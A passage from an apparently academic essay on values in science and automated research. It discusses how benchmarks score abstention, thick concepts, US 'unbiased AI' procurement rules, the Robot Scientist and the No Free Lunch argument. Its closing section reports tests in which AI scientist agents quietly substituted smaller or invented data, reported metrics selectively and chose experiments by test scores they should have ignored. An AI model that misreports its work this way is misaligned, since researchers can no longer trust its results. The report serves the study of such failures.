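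Human assessors are slow and expensive, so search researchers have begun to use language models in their place. Voorhees's result is somewhat encouraging, because a model could disagree with people as often as they disagree with each other and still produce the same ranking of search systems. But if a search system uses the same language model to order its results, the model's biases will affect both the results and their assessment, which will probably miss the mistakes those biases cause.

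Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compares two methods for the related task of grading short answers against an answer on file. On 240 randomly chosen replies, a language model's grades matched carefully checked labels 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for a simple word-matching program. Replacing the language model with this program changed two of Moon's conclusions. One difference between them is that the program counted a reply as a refusal only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", while the language model also recognised less direct refusals.

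### When should a tool decline to answer?

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods when they don't have the answer, which researchers call hallucinating. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's. They argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

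Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning a point if it guesses and none if it declines.

They propose deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining when the answer's probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). This is the loss-based threshold for accepting a hypothesis, with L as the loss from a false acceptance and 1 as the loss from a miss.

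Suppose System A answers all 100 questions on a test, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, while System B gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 50. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and a declined question scores zero, then A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 45 − 5L. They tie when L is 3/7.

| Penalty per error | Answering pays above | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
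| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 3/7 | 30% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 |

A is better below 3/7, and B is better above it. If A knows exactly what B knows but guesses where B declines, the 30 per cent is the accuracy of A's guesses, since A gets 15 of those 50 questions right and 35 wrong. A is the better choice for anyone who would accept guesses that are right that often.

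Everyone can agree on which answers were right, but the ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which varies between benchmarks. Ordinary accuracy sets it at 0, and a recent measure called the net score sets it at 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search a set of documents before they answer, sets it at 4 because its designers want a system to answer only when it is at least 80 per cent confident. A would win with a penalty of 0, and B would win with a penalty of 1 or 4.

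*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declines to answer far more often and makes many fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

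Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the answers differ. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to climb an ordinary leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 per error stated in the question, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but every penalty above 0 fits that ranking, including 0.1, at which A scores 56 and B scores 44.5.

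Instead they suggest writing the penalty into each question, so that grading is objective even if the penalty is arbitrary. Mathematicians do something similar when they list the axioms behind a proof. Stating the penalty also helps the system being tested, because a system that could tell when it was guessing could answer like A when errors aren't penalized and like B when each error loses a point. Such a system might be the best choice at every penalty, and then people with different values would have no reason to disagree about which system to use.

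Current evidence suggests that models adapt only partly to the stated penalty for errors. The four leading models in the 2026 paper, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 models 1,273 medical questions and varied the penalty. No model declined any question at any penalty, though the models got between 6 and 36 per cent of the answers wrong. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o declined 21 per cent of the time when the penalty for an error was 100 points and 5 per cent when the prompt mentioned no penalty.

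Moon found that the wording of a prompt can matter much more than the penalty. In tests of 12 versions of small open models, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average share of refusals from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent barely changed the share. A developer who saw only the 91 per cent might conclude that the models were weighing the risk of error.

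An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. The model gives an answer and estimates the probability that it is correct, and a separate program withholds the answer if that probability is below the user's threshold. This is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others. When Moon tried it, the program let through 46 per cent of answers at a threshold of 50 per cent, 17 per cent at 75 and 4 per cent at 90. But the raw estimates first had to be corrected using questions with known answers. When Moon corrected them on one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75 per cent than declining every question. Applying the threshold outside the model therefore works only if the probabilities remain accurate on the user's own questions.

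Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that most users never state a confidence threshold. When someone asks a tool for the legal limit on a solvent in drinking water, the tool's training determines how unsure it must be before it declines to answer.

### Words that describe and judge at once

A tool might find every relevant document and estimate its confidence accurately, yet still be unable to answer without making a value judgement. This happens when the question contains what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel", "generous" or "reckless". Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much.

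The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values can be entangled. Someone who calls a teacher very cruel has already criticised the teacher and doesn't need to add that cruelty is bad. But a historian can write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, which is a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine.

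Putnam thought the word "cruel" couldn't be split into a neutral description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate disapproval. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into bad habits to stop them from using their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thought nobody could tell which new cases the word covers without understanding the evaluation behind it.

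Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* quotes a related idea about scientific results from Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the science of wellbeing. She defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person) or political value judgement. "Long commutes reduce wellbeing" is a mixed claim. Suppose people who move to a larger house further from work are in a worse mood on most days but more satisfied with their lives overall. The claim is true of them if wellbeing is defined as daily mood and false if it is defined as satisfaction with life, and more data about the commuters will not show which definition is right.

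Dung stresses that this differs from inductive risk, because the value judgement is part of the claim and would remain even if the evidence were complete. Dung also counts the claim that an AI system is aligned with human goals as a mixed claim.

### Is it safe, did poverty fall, was it a success?

Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000. Hardly anyone would call it safe as a cold remedy, but most doctors would call it safe enough for a cancer that kills half of its patients within a year. A tool could replace "safe" with a measure, such as fewer than one death per 5,000 patients. The drug passes this test in both uses, so the measure doesn't reflect the difference between them that people care about.

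A better measure might compare the deaths a drug causes with the deaths it prevents. The comparison is easy if a cancer drug saves 500 patients in every 10,000 and kills one. But if a painkiller relieves severe pain in 5,000 patients and blinds one, someone has to weigh blindness against pain. The tool can look up both numbers, but no document it could retrieve will settle as a matter of fact how much weight each outcome deserves.

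"Did poverty fall?" is difficult for a different reason, because the answer depends on how the poverty line is set. Imagine a country where each household in the poorest fifth lives on $18 a day and the median household lives on $40. Ten years later, after adjusting for prices, those figures are $22 and $60. If the poverty line is fixed at $20, the poverty rate has fallen from 20 per cent to zero. If the line is half the median, it has risen from $20 to $30, and the poverty rate is still 20 per cent. The poorest households are now $8 below this line instead of $2, so by this measure their poverty has deepened.

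Each line reflects a view of what is bad about being poor. A fixed line makes sense if the trouble is lacking food, heating and shelter, while one that rises with other people's incomes makes sense if it is being unable to take part in ordinary life. Adam Smith gave an early example of the second view in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he counted a linen shirt as a necessity because a labourer in his day would be ashamed to appear in public without one. Economists can measure both kinds of poverty very accurately and still disagree about whether poverty fell.

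Suppose a regulator bans the water company's solvent to cut its concentration in the river by 80 per cent. The concentration falls by 90 per cent, which should prevent three cancers, and 150 factory workers lose their jobs. Whether the ban met its target is a factual question. Whether the concentration would have fallen anyway, for example because the factory was about to close, is also a factual question, but a harder one. The workers may accept the answers to both and still deny that the ban was a success. If a tool defines success as meeting the target, its answer is clear but does not address their objection, and a regulator could then guarantee success by choosing an easy target.

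### Replacing the word with a measure

Defenders of value-free science can reply that the tool should always name its measure. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a well-known version of this reply in *The Structure of Science* (1961). A physiologist can find that an animal has few red blood cells and call it anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad. Nagel thought scientists could treat other evaluative terms the same way, by separating the judgement that something has a property from the judgement that the property is good or bad.

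The reply works well for much of what a retrieval tool does. "The share of households living on less than $20 a day fell from 20 per cent to zero" is true whatever anyone thinks about poverty, and a checker can compare it with the data. Like Betz's conditional findings, it can be useful to readers with different values.

However, the person who asked whether poverty fell now has an answer to a different question. That may be harmless for an economist who knows both measures, but a voter who reads "poverty fell to zero" will probably take it as good news about poverty in the ordinary sense, which it may not be. The tool can avoid this by dropping the word "poverty", but someone still has to choose which of the many measures it mentions first.

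Measures also need maintenance. Doctors rarely dispute what anaemia is, so a red blood cell count can serve as a measure of it for decades. A measure of cruelty based on pain would need an exception for surgeons, then another for dentists, and it would still miss the cruelty of ruining someone's talent. Whoever writes the exceptions is using the concept of cruelty, which is the evaluative concept the measure was meant to replace. The measure can still be useful, but its developers have to keep thinking about cruelty to maintain it.

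### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in US procurement

The US government's rules for buying language models include a version of the distinction between facts and values. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies must apply them.

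The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for "factual information or analysis", to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts or can readily see those judgements.

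The memorandum covers every language model that a federal agency buys, except in national security systems, where following its principles is encouraged but not required. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. A vendor must supply at least the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

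Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In a May letter about the memorandum, the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

The memorandum recognises that the principles matter to different degrees in different tasks, and notes that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Such a tool is much like one that looks up boiling points, at least until it has to decide which incidents are serious enough to include.

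The exception for judgements that users can see is also sensible. If an official asks whether poverty fell, a model can say that it fell when measured against a fixed poverty line but stayed level against a relative one, and the official can see what each answer assumes. A model that used one line without saying so would be harder to assess. The truth-seeking principle wouldn't rule this out, because both figures are accurate, and the neutrality principle would apply only if the developer had chosen the line deliberately and for partisan reasons. A model that had merely picked up the more common line from its training data could satisfy both principles.

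"Ideological" is an evaluative word, and the memorandum doesn't define it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the executive order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among ideological biases or social agendas. Supporters of such programmes often see them as ordinary fairness, while opponents see them as partisan. The order adopts the opponents' view, so a vendor can't learn what neutrality requires just by checking facts.

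The memorandum also sets no pass mark for neutrality. It lets agencies ask for the results of vendors' bias tests and gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to assess similar claims by two parties and compare the tone of the replies. If the claims are equally well supported, a difference in tone is a sign of bias. But if one party correctly says that unemployment fell and the other wrongly says that crime rose, a truthful model will treat the claims differently. The tester therefore has to know which claims are true to judge neutrality from the comparison. For a claim such as "our policy was a success", the tester must first choose a measure of success.

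## Robot scientists and whether choosing a hypothesis needs values

A retrieval tool can find only what is already known. If nobody knows what a gene does, someone has to form hypotheses and run experiments to choose between them. More than twenty years ago, engineers built a machine that automated a small example of this work. The philosophers Sikorski and Liu now cite it as evidence that science can accept hypotheses without relying on non-epistemic values.

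### How the Robot Scientist worked

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a machine that worked out what certain genes of baker's yeast do. Many genes carry the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction in the cell. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) reports that yeast has about 6,000 genes, and that the functions of around 30 per cent of them were still unknown. The team first tested the machine on genes with known functions so that they could check its answers.

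The machine started with a model of the part of yeast's chemistry in which a chain of reactions turns simple chemicals into three amino acids that the cell needs. In the model, yeast grows if and only if some chain of working reactions leads from the chemicals in its food to all three amino acids. The team withheld information about which gene was responsible for each reaction.

The system then formed hypotheses. If yeast with one gene removed can't grow on basic food, some reaction in the chain must depend on the missing gene. Each reaction whose loss would explain the failure is one hypothesis. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a fact that would explain it.

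The system could choose between the hypotheses by adding one or two chemicals to the food and seeing whether growth returned. Suppose the missing gene is needed to turn chorismate into prephenate. Adding prephenate will restore growth because it comes after the missing step, but adding chorismate won't because the cell still can't convert it. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, lists these results for one yeast gene.

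The team had eight strains, each missing a different gene, and nine chemicals to use singly or in pairs. This made 360 possible experiments, and running them all would take more than 180 days, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. The system therefore worked out what each hypothesis predicted for a sample of the experiments, and picked the experiment it expected to lead to a single answer at the lowest cost.

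A robot mixed the yeast with the food, and an instrument measured the growth. A technician moved the trays in and out of the incubators, but nobody helped design the experiments or interpret the results. The system eliminated every hypothesis that had predicted the wrong outcome, then chose the next experiment to test the rest. Each round took two days, and the team allowed up to five rounds.

The Robot Scientist reached a given accuracy at a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and at a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random. Craven quotes the team's finding that it needed about as many rounds as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that a successor called Adam formed and tested hypotheses about genes whose functions were unknown.

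### The case for value-free acceptance

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, argue that systems like this use only epistemic values to construct and test hypotheses. They conclude that automation seems to support the possibility of science that meets the value-free ideal. Their opponents hold that non-epistemic values are necessary to justify scientific claims. In principle, one genuine exception would be enough to refute this view.

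The elimination step fits their description well. If a hypothesis predicts growth and the yeast doesn't grow, the hypothesis is rejected, regardless of who wanted it to be true. The system must also estimate how probable each remaining hypothesis is. According to *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001), it does this by measuring how much shorter a full description of the results becomes with the hypothesis than without it. Each extra unit of this compression doubles the probability. The measure favours simplicity and agreement with the data, both of which are on Kuhn's list.

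King and other builders of robot scientists do talk about values. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) write in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* that a robot scientist's design "must incorporate values", because otherwise people would have to evaluate its theories. But the values they list are also Kuhn's.

### Where the price comes in

The rule for choosing experiments contains something that isn't on Kuhn's list. In its exact form, the expected cost of finding the right hypothesis is:

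EC(H) = the lowest value, over all available experiments t, of C(t) + p(t) × EC(H₊) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H₋)

Here H is the set of remaining hypotheses and p(t) is the probability that the yeast grows in experiment t. H₊ is the set of hypotheses that would remain if it grew, and H₋ the set that would remain if it didn't. The cost is zero once only one hypothesis is left. King and colleagues define C(t) as "the monetary price of the trial". Solving the formula exactly can take too much computing, so the system approximates the later costs from the average price of the remaining experiments and how many of them it will probably need.

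Prices made a large difference because the most expensive of the nine chemicals cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Saving money is a non-epistemic value, so the Robot Scientist used one. The question is whether that value affected which hypotheses the system accepted or only how it reached them.

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and no test ever gives a wrong result. One kind of test costs £40 and rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so finding the right one takes three tests and costs £120. Another kind costs £5 and checks a single hypothesis. This approach takes at most seven tests and costs at most £35, because after seven failures only the eighth hypothesis is left. On average, it takes about 4.4 tests and costs about £22.

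If each round takes two days, the expensive tests take six days and the cheap ones take nearly nine on average, or 14 at worst. A laboratory that would pay more than about £36 for each day saved should buy the expensive tests. The formula has no term for time, so it would choose the cheap ones. Bryant and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations of the real task. Always running the cheapest experiment cost less in total than their system's choices, but it took ten days to reach 80 per cent accuracy, compared with four for the system and six for random choice.

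Both kinds of test in the example lead to the same hypothesis. How the laboratory values money and time affects which kind it runs and how much it spends, but only the evidence determines which hypothesis it chooses. The price is therefore no objection to Sikorski and Liu, whose claim is about justification. It would be an objection only on the stricter version of the value-free ideal, which also covers the gathering of evidence.

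Money can still affect acceptance when tests are unreliable. King and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of the robot's readings of growth or no growth were noise, mostly because of contamination, and they ran controls to guard against it. If a quarter of all results were wrong, the true hypothesis would survive three halving tests only 42 per cent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would raise this to 60 per cent, but would increase the cost from £120 to £360. Running each test five times would raise it to 72 per cent, at a cost of £600. Someone has to decide when the answer is reliable enough to stop paying for repeats, and Rudner would say that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

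Adam needed a similar decision. According to Craven, it investigated 20 hypotheses about enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, and confirmed 12 new ones at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The team also checked the conclusions with manual experiments, which reduced the risk of error but did not remove the need for a standard.

Sikorski and Liu can reply that a standard for accepting a hypothesis may rest on epistemic aims alone, as Levi thought. This is plausible for yeast genes, since a wrong entry in a table of gene functions wastes some biologists' time and rarely hurts anyone. It is less plausible for drug design, which King and colleagues named in 2005 as a possible next use of the method. The Robot Scientist is therefore a fairly good exception to the claim that accepting a hypothesis *always* requires a moral judgement, though partly because it studies yeast genes.

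Running out of money or materials matters less, as long as the system reports that it hasn't finished. If the cheap tests in the example were limited to five rounds, three hypotheses would remain in three of the eight cases. The real system had the same problem because only 9 of the pathway's 22 chemicals were available. For five of the eight genes, it ended with two to four candidate reactions that no available experiment could distinguish. A list of the remaining candidates is accurate whatever the reader values. A value judgement might be needed only if someone insisted on a single answer.

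### What the theorem proves

The Robot Scientist could finish eliminating hypotheses because it began with a short list of possible reactions. Without such a list, elimination would never end, because endlessly many hypotheses fit the same results. For example, the yeast results also fit the hypothesis that a gene controls one reaction until a future date and a different one afterwards, and no experiment run so far counts against this. This is the most general form of underdetermination, and opponents of the value-free ideal argue that only non-epistemic values can settle the choice between the remaining hypotheses.

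One version of the argument uses the No Free Lunch theorem from machine learning. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes examples with known answers and produces a rule for predicting new ones. According to the theorem, if we average over every possible pattern of answers and weight each one equally, all learning algorithms predict unseen cases equally well, and no better than random guessing.

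Suppose a program has learned from 98 compounds and must predict whether two more are toxic. All four possible pairs of answers are consistent with the 98 known results.

| True answers for the two compounds | Score for predicting "yes, yes" | Score for predicting "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 100% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 50% | 100% |
| No, yes | 50% | 0% |
| No, no | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

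The other two predictions also average 50 per cent. The average doesn't depend on how the program arrived at its prediction or what it learned from the 98 compounds. Even if all 98 were toxic and the new ones closely resemble them, the average gives "no, no" as much weight as "yes, yes".

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, applies this to science. If we assume only that the regularities we are looking for fit past data, every hypothesis has the same average expected error, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. Simplicity and the other epistemic values can't easily help, because they need a justification too, and the usual one is that they lead to accurate theories. Dotan argues that the natural solution is to use non-epistemic values.

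Dotan wanted an argument that doesn't depend on the subject or on human limitations. Critics of the value-free ideal often take their examples from politically charged or practical fields, so a defender can reply that physics is different. Because the theorem isn't about any particular subject, the argument, if it works, applies to the Robot Scientist's research on yeast genes as much as to research on pesticides.

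### Must every possibility count equally?

Critics of Dotan dispute the premise that giving each pattern equal weight assumes nothing, because the weights depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we describe a compound as either harmless or toxic, equal weights give it a probability of 1/2 of being harmless. If we describe it as harmless, toxic to the liver or toxic to the kidneys, they give it a probability of 1/3, and the same compound can't have both probabilities. Dotan could avoid the contradiction by declaring one description correct, but that would add an assumption about the problem to an argument that was supposed to need none.

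Using equal weights also means assuming that the answers behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so even a million toxic compounds would give us no evidence about the next one. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, makes the related point that averaging over all possible patterns is essentially the same as assigning them equal probabilities.

A chemist who thinks that similar compounds behave alike will use different weights. If the two new compounds are closely related, the chemist might assign a probability of 0.4 each to "yes, yes" and "no, no" and 0.1 to each mixed pair. Learning that the first is toxic then raises the probability that the second is toxic from 0.5 to 0.8. If similar compounds do behave alike, the chemist can expect to do better than chance. The theorem doesn't count against this assumption, which is a belief about chemistry, not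 a value judgement.

Sikorski and Liu dispute a different step, the claim that No Free Lunch theorems entail that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. A simple case supports them. Suppose a prediction can be a probability, and we score it by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for toxic and 0 for harmless. A prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whatever the truth is. A prediction of 1 has an error of either 0 or 1, and averages 0.5. The cautious prediction therefore has a lower average error even when both outcomes are weighted equally. This scoring rule fails to meet a condition Schurz states, that each possible size of error must be equally common for every prediction. The example does little to defend science, however, because a scientist could always answer "50 per cent" without having learned anything.

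Dotan's last step, from the failure of accuracy to the use of non-epistemic values, is also open to doubt. David Hume argued that we cannot justify the belief that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones without already assuming that they will. Dotan regards the challenge from the theorem as distinct from Hume's problem, but a reply to Hume's sceptic applies to both. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, that if no epistemic reason can provide such a justification, no moral or political reason can either. Otherwise moral or political values would have solved Hume's problem. For example, hoping that the solvent is harmless gives someone no better grounds for predicting that it is.

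Values may still play a part in choosing a hypothesis, since someone with no epistemic reason to prefer either of two hypotheses may act on the one that would do less harm if it were wrong. Levi and Rudner disagreed about whether that is also a reason to accept it.

### Assumptions and values in learning algorithms

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson reaches a conclusion like Dotan's without relying on the theorem. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, free of selfish motives and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free learning algorithm. Any algorithm that goes beyond its data needs assumptions that the data don't supply, which she calls canons of inference. She rejects the usual defence, that engineers can restrict themselves to Kuhn's epistemic values when they choose these assumptions. Against it she uses Longino's argument that we can't cleanly separate such values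 from social and political ones, and the argument from inductive risk.

One of Johnson's examples, as Sterkenburg recounts it, is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the clinical trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Women then took doses that were too high. The assumption that one kind of body can stand for all looks like ordinary simplicity. Johnson thinks it reflected the social values that had made men the standard case, so simplicity itself was political in that setting. On Steel's definition, however, simplicity wasn't an epistemic value there, because the assumption was false.

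Johnson limits her claim to algorithms that replace or supplement human decisions, use real data and affect people. Her main case, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, clearly qualifies. A machine that assigns reactions to yeast genes is a more borderline case. She also considers a fallback position, that the value-free ideal applies only to updating probabilities on fixed evidence. She allows that this might be defensible but thinks a program restricted to it would be of very little use. The Robot Scientist's elimination step resembles this kind of updating, and it was useful only because people had already supplied the model, the chemicals and the strains.

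Sterkenburg disputes the inference that needing assumptions means needing values. An assumption about how the world works is a factual claim, and it would take a separate argument to show that it is a value. In Sterkenburg's account, learning algorithms combine a general rule with assumptions about a particular subject. One general rule is Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence, which philosophers justify as a requirement of rationality. One specific assumption is that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystal form. A mineralogist who believes this can examine one sample of a salt and conclude that all other samples very probably have the same form. The mineralogist makes this assumption because it seems to be true of crystals.

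Andrews (2025) similarly argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning can't begin without concepts or theories. An argument that data are never enough therefore shows that scientists need theories, but a further argument is needed to show that they need politics.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic values inevitably enter when people build real algorithms. One example is a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits. Its developers trained it on postcodes from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They had to judge whether this handwriting was representative enough, and they found that the program failed on styles missing from its training data. If it couldn't read a seven with a bar through it, letters from people who write sevens that way would go astray, so deciding how much variety is enough means deciding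 whose mail it is important to deliver correctly.

Johnson and Sterkenburg also differ on what counts as part of the algorithm, which affects how they classify the same decision. Suppose a program predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend, and the program labels 50 high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend. In the second, 20 will reoffend, and the program labels 20 high-risk, of whom 16 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, since 80 per cent of the people given it reoffend. But the program wrongly labels 20 per cent of those who won't reoffend in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally can't equalise both the reliability of the label and the rates of error.

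Developers have to choose which kind of equality matters more. Johnson treats this choice as one of the assumptions the algorithm needs to draw any conclusions. Sterkenburg prefers to treat it as part of stating what the algorithm should learn, before asking how it should learn it. The choice is moral on either view. But on Sterkenburg's view, a developer could make it openly and then have purely epistemic reasons for much of what follows, although Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can fully separate the two stages in a real project.

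The Robot Scientist's builders chose their model for both evidential and practical reasons. They believed its reactions were real because textbooks and their own growth experiments supported them. They also limited it to about ten reactions. Gower and colleagues explain that leaving facts out of Adam's later model kept the calculations manageable and the hypotheses testable with the available equipment. Such simplifications can hide true answers. Removing a gene reveals nothing in this kind of experiment if a second gene does the same job. In the 2004 trial, the team could study only 8 of the pathway's 16 genes, because yeast missing any one of the other 8 still grew on basic food. In 2005 King and colleagues planned to add strains with two genes removed.

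## Experiments run by language-model agents

The Robot Scientist had 360 possible experiments and measured only whether the yeast grew. A language-model agent has far more freedom. It can take a request in ordinary words, choose the data, write the code, decide what to measure and write up the result as a paper. Whether its result is right or wrong depends on how much the request specifies.

Suppose the water company has a program that predicts which compounds are toxic, and asks an agent to find out whether adding data from cell cultures improves it. The agent tests both versions on 1,000 compounds, of which 100 are toxic. The old version catches 60 of the toxic compounds and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, while the new version catches 80 and wrongly flags 60. The old version is more accurate overall, at 94 per cent against 92, but it misses 40 toxic compounds, twice as many as the new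 one.

Even if everyone agrees to use accuracy, leaving out some compounds can change which version scores higher. Suppose laboratories disagree about 50 compounds that the test lists as harmless, and these account for 45 of the new version's false alarms and 5 of the old version's. Without them, the new version's accuracy is about 96 per cent and the old version's is about 94. An analyst could defend leaving them out because their labels are unreliable, or keeping them in because the river will contain disputed compounds too.

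The agent also needs a fair comparison, a stopping rule and a definition of success. If it spends a day tuning the new version and no time on the old one, any improvement may come only from the tuning. If it can keep trying variants until one appears to work, it will probably find one. With 20 useless variants, each tested independently at the 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like an improvement. Someone also has to decide how large an improvement must be to justify the cost of the cell cultures.

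An experiment has a right answer, apart from the effects of chance, once the request specifies the measure, the exclusions, the comparison, the stopping rule and the definition of success. Some of these choices depend on values more than others. A stopping rule protects anyone who wants to know the truth, whatever else they want, but whether to measure accuracy or missed poisons depends on how bad it is to miss a poison.

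### Testing two AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper. The task was to sort rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as accepting only rows with exactly three triangles. They invented the task so that the systems' language models could not have seen it in training.

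The first test was for inappropriate benchmark selection. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, which gave each dataset a meaningless name and the best earlier score on it. The order of the list changed between runs. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and 82.4 per cent of the time it took the first four on the list. A random pick would produce those four about once in 4,845 tries. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, which had the highest earlier scores. The easiest fifth made up 47.1 per cent of its choices, but only 18.0 per cent when the list left out the scores.

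The second test looked for data leakage, which happens when a program learns from the cases meant to test it. Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no leakage in 20 runs of each system. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent in four runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. It did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

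To test for metric misuse, the team designed two equally defensible measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The team corrupted the test labels so that one measure would give a lower score than the other. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the lower score. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and reported others, including some it had devised itself.

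The last test was for post-hoc selection, the practice of running many experiments and reporting the one that happened to score best. Machine-learning researchers normally keep a test set aside until the end and use other data to choose between versions of a program. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on every part of the data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the other data had the worst test score, and had each system choose a candidate ten times per project. The reversal would not have changed the choices of a system that ignored test scores.

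| System | Chose the best candidate, original scores | Chose the best candidate, reversed test scores | Chose the worst candidate, original scores | Chose the worst candidate, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

"Best" and "worst" refer here to the data researchers are supposed to base their choice on. Both systems were strongly influenced by the data they should have ignored.

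### Broken rules and open choices

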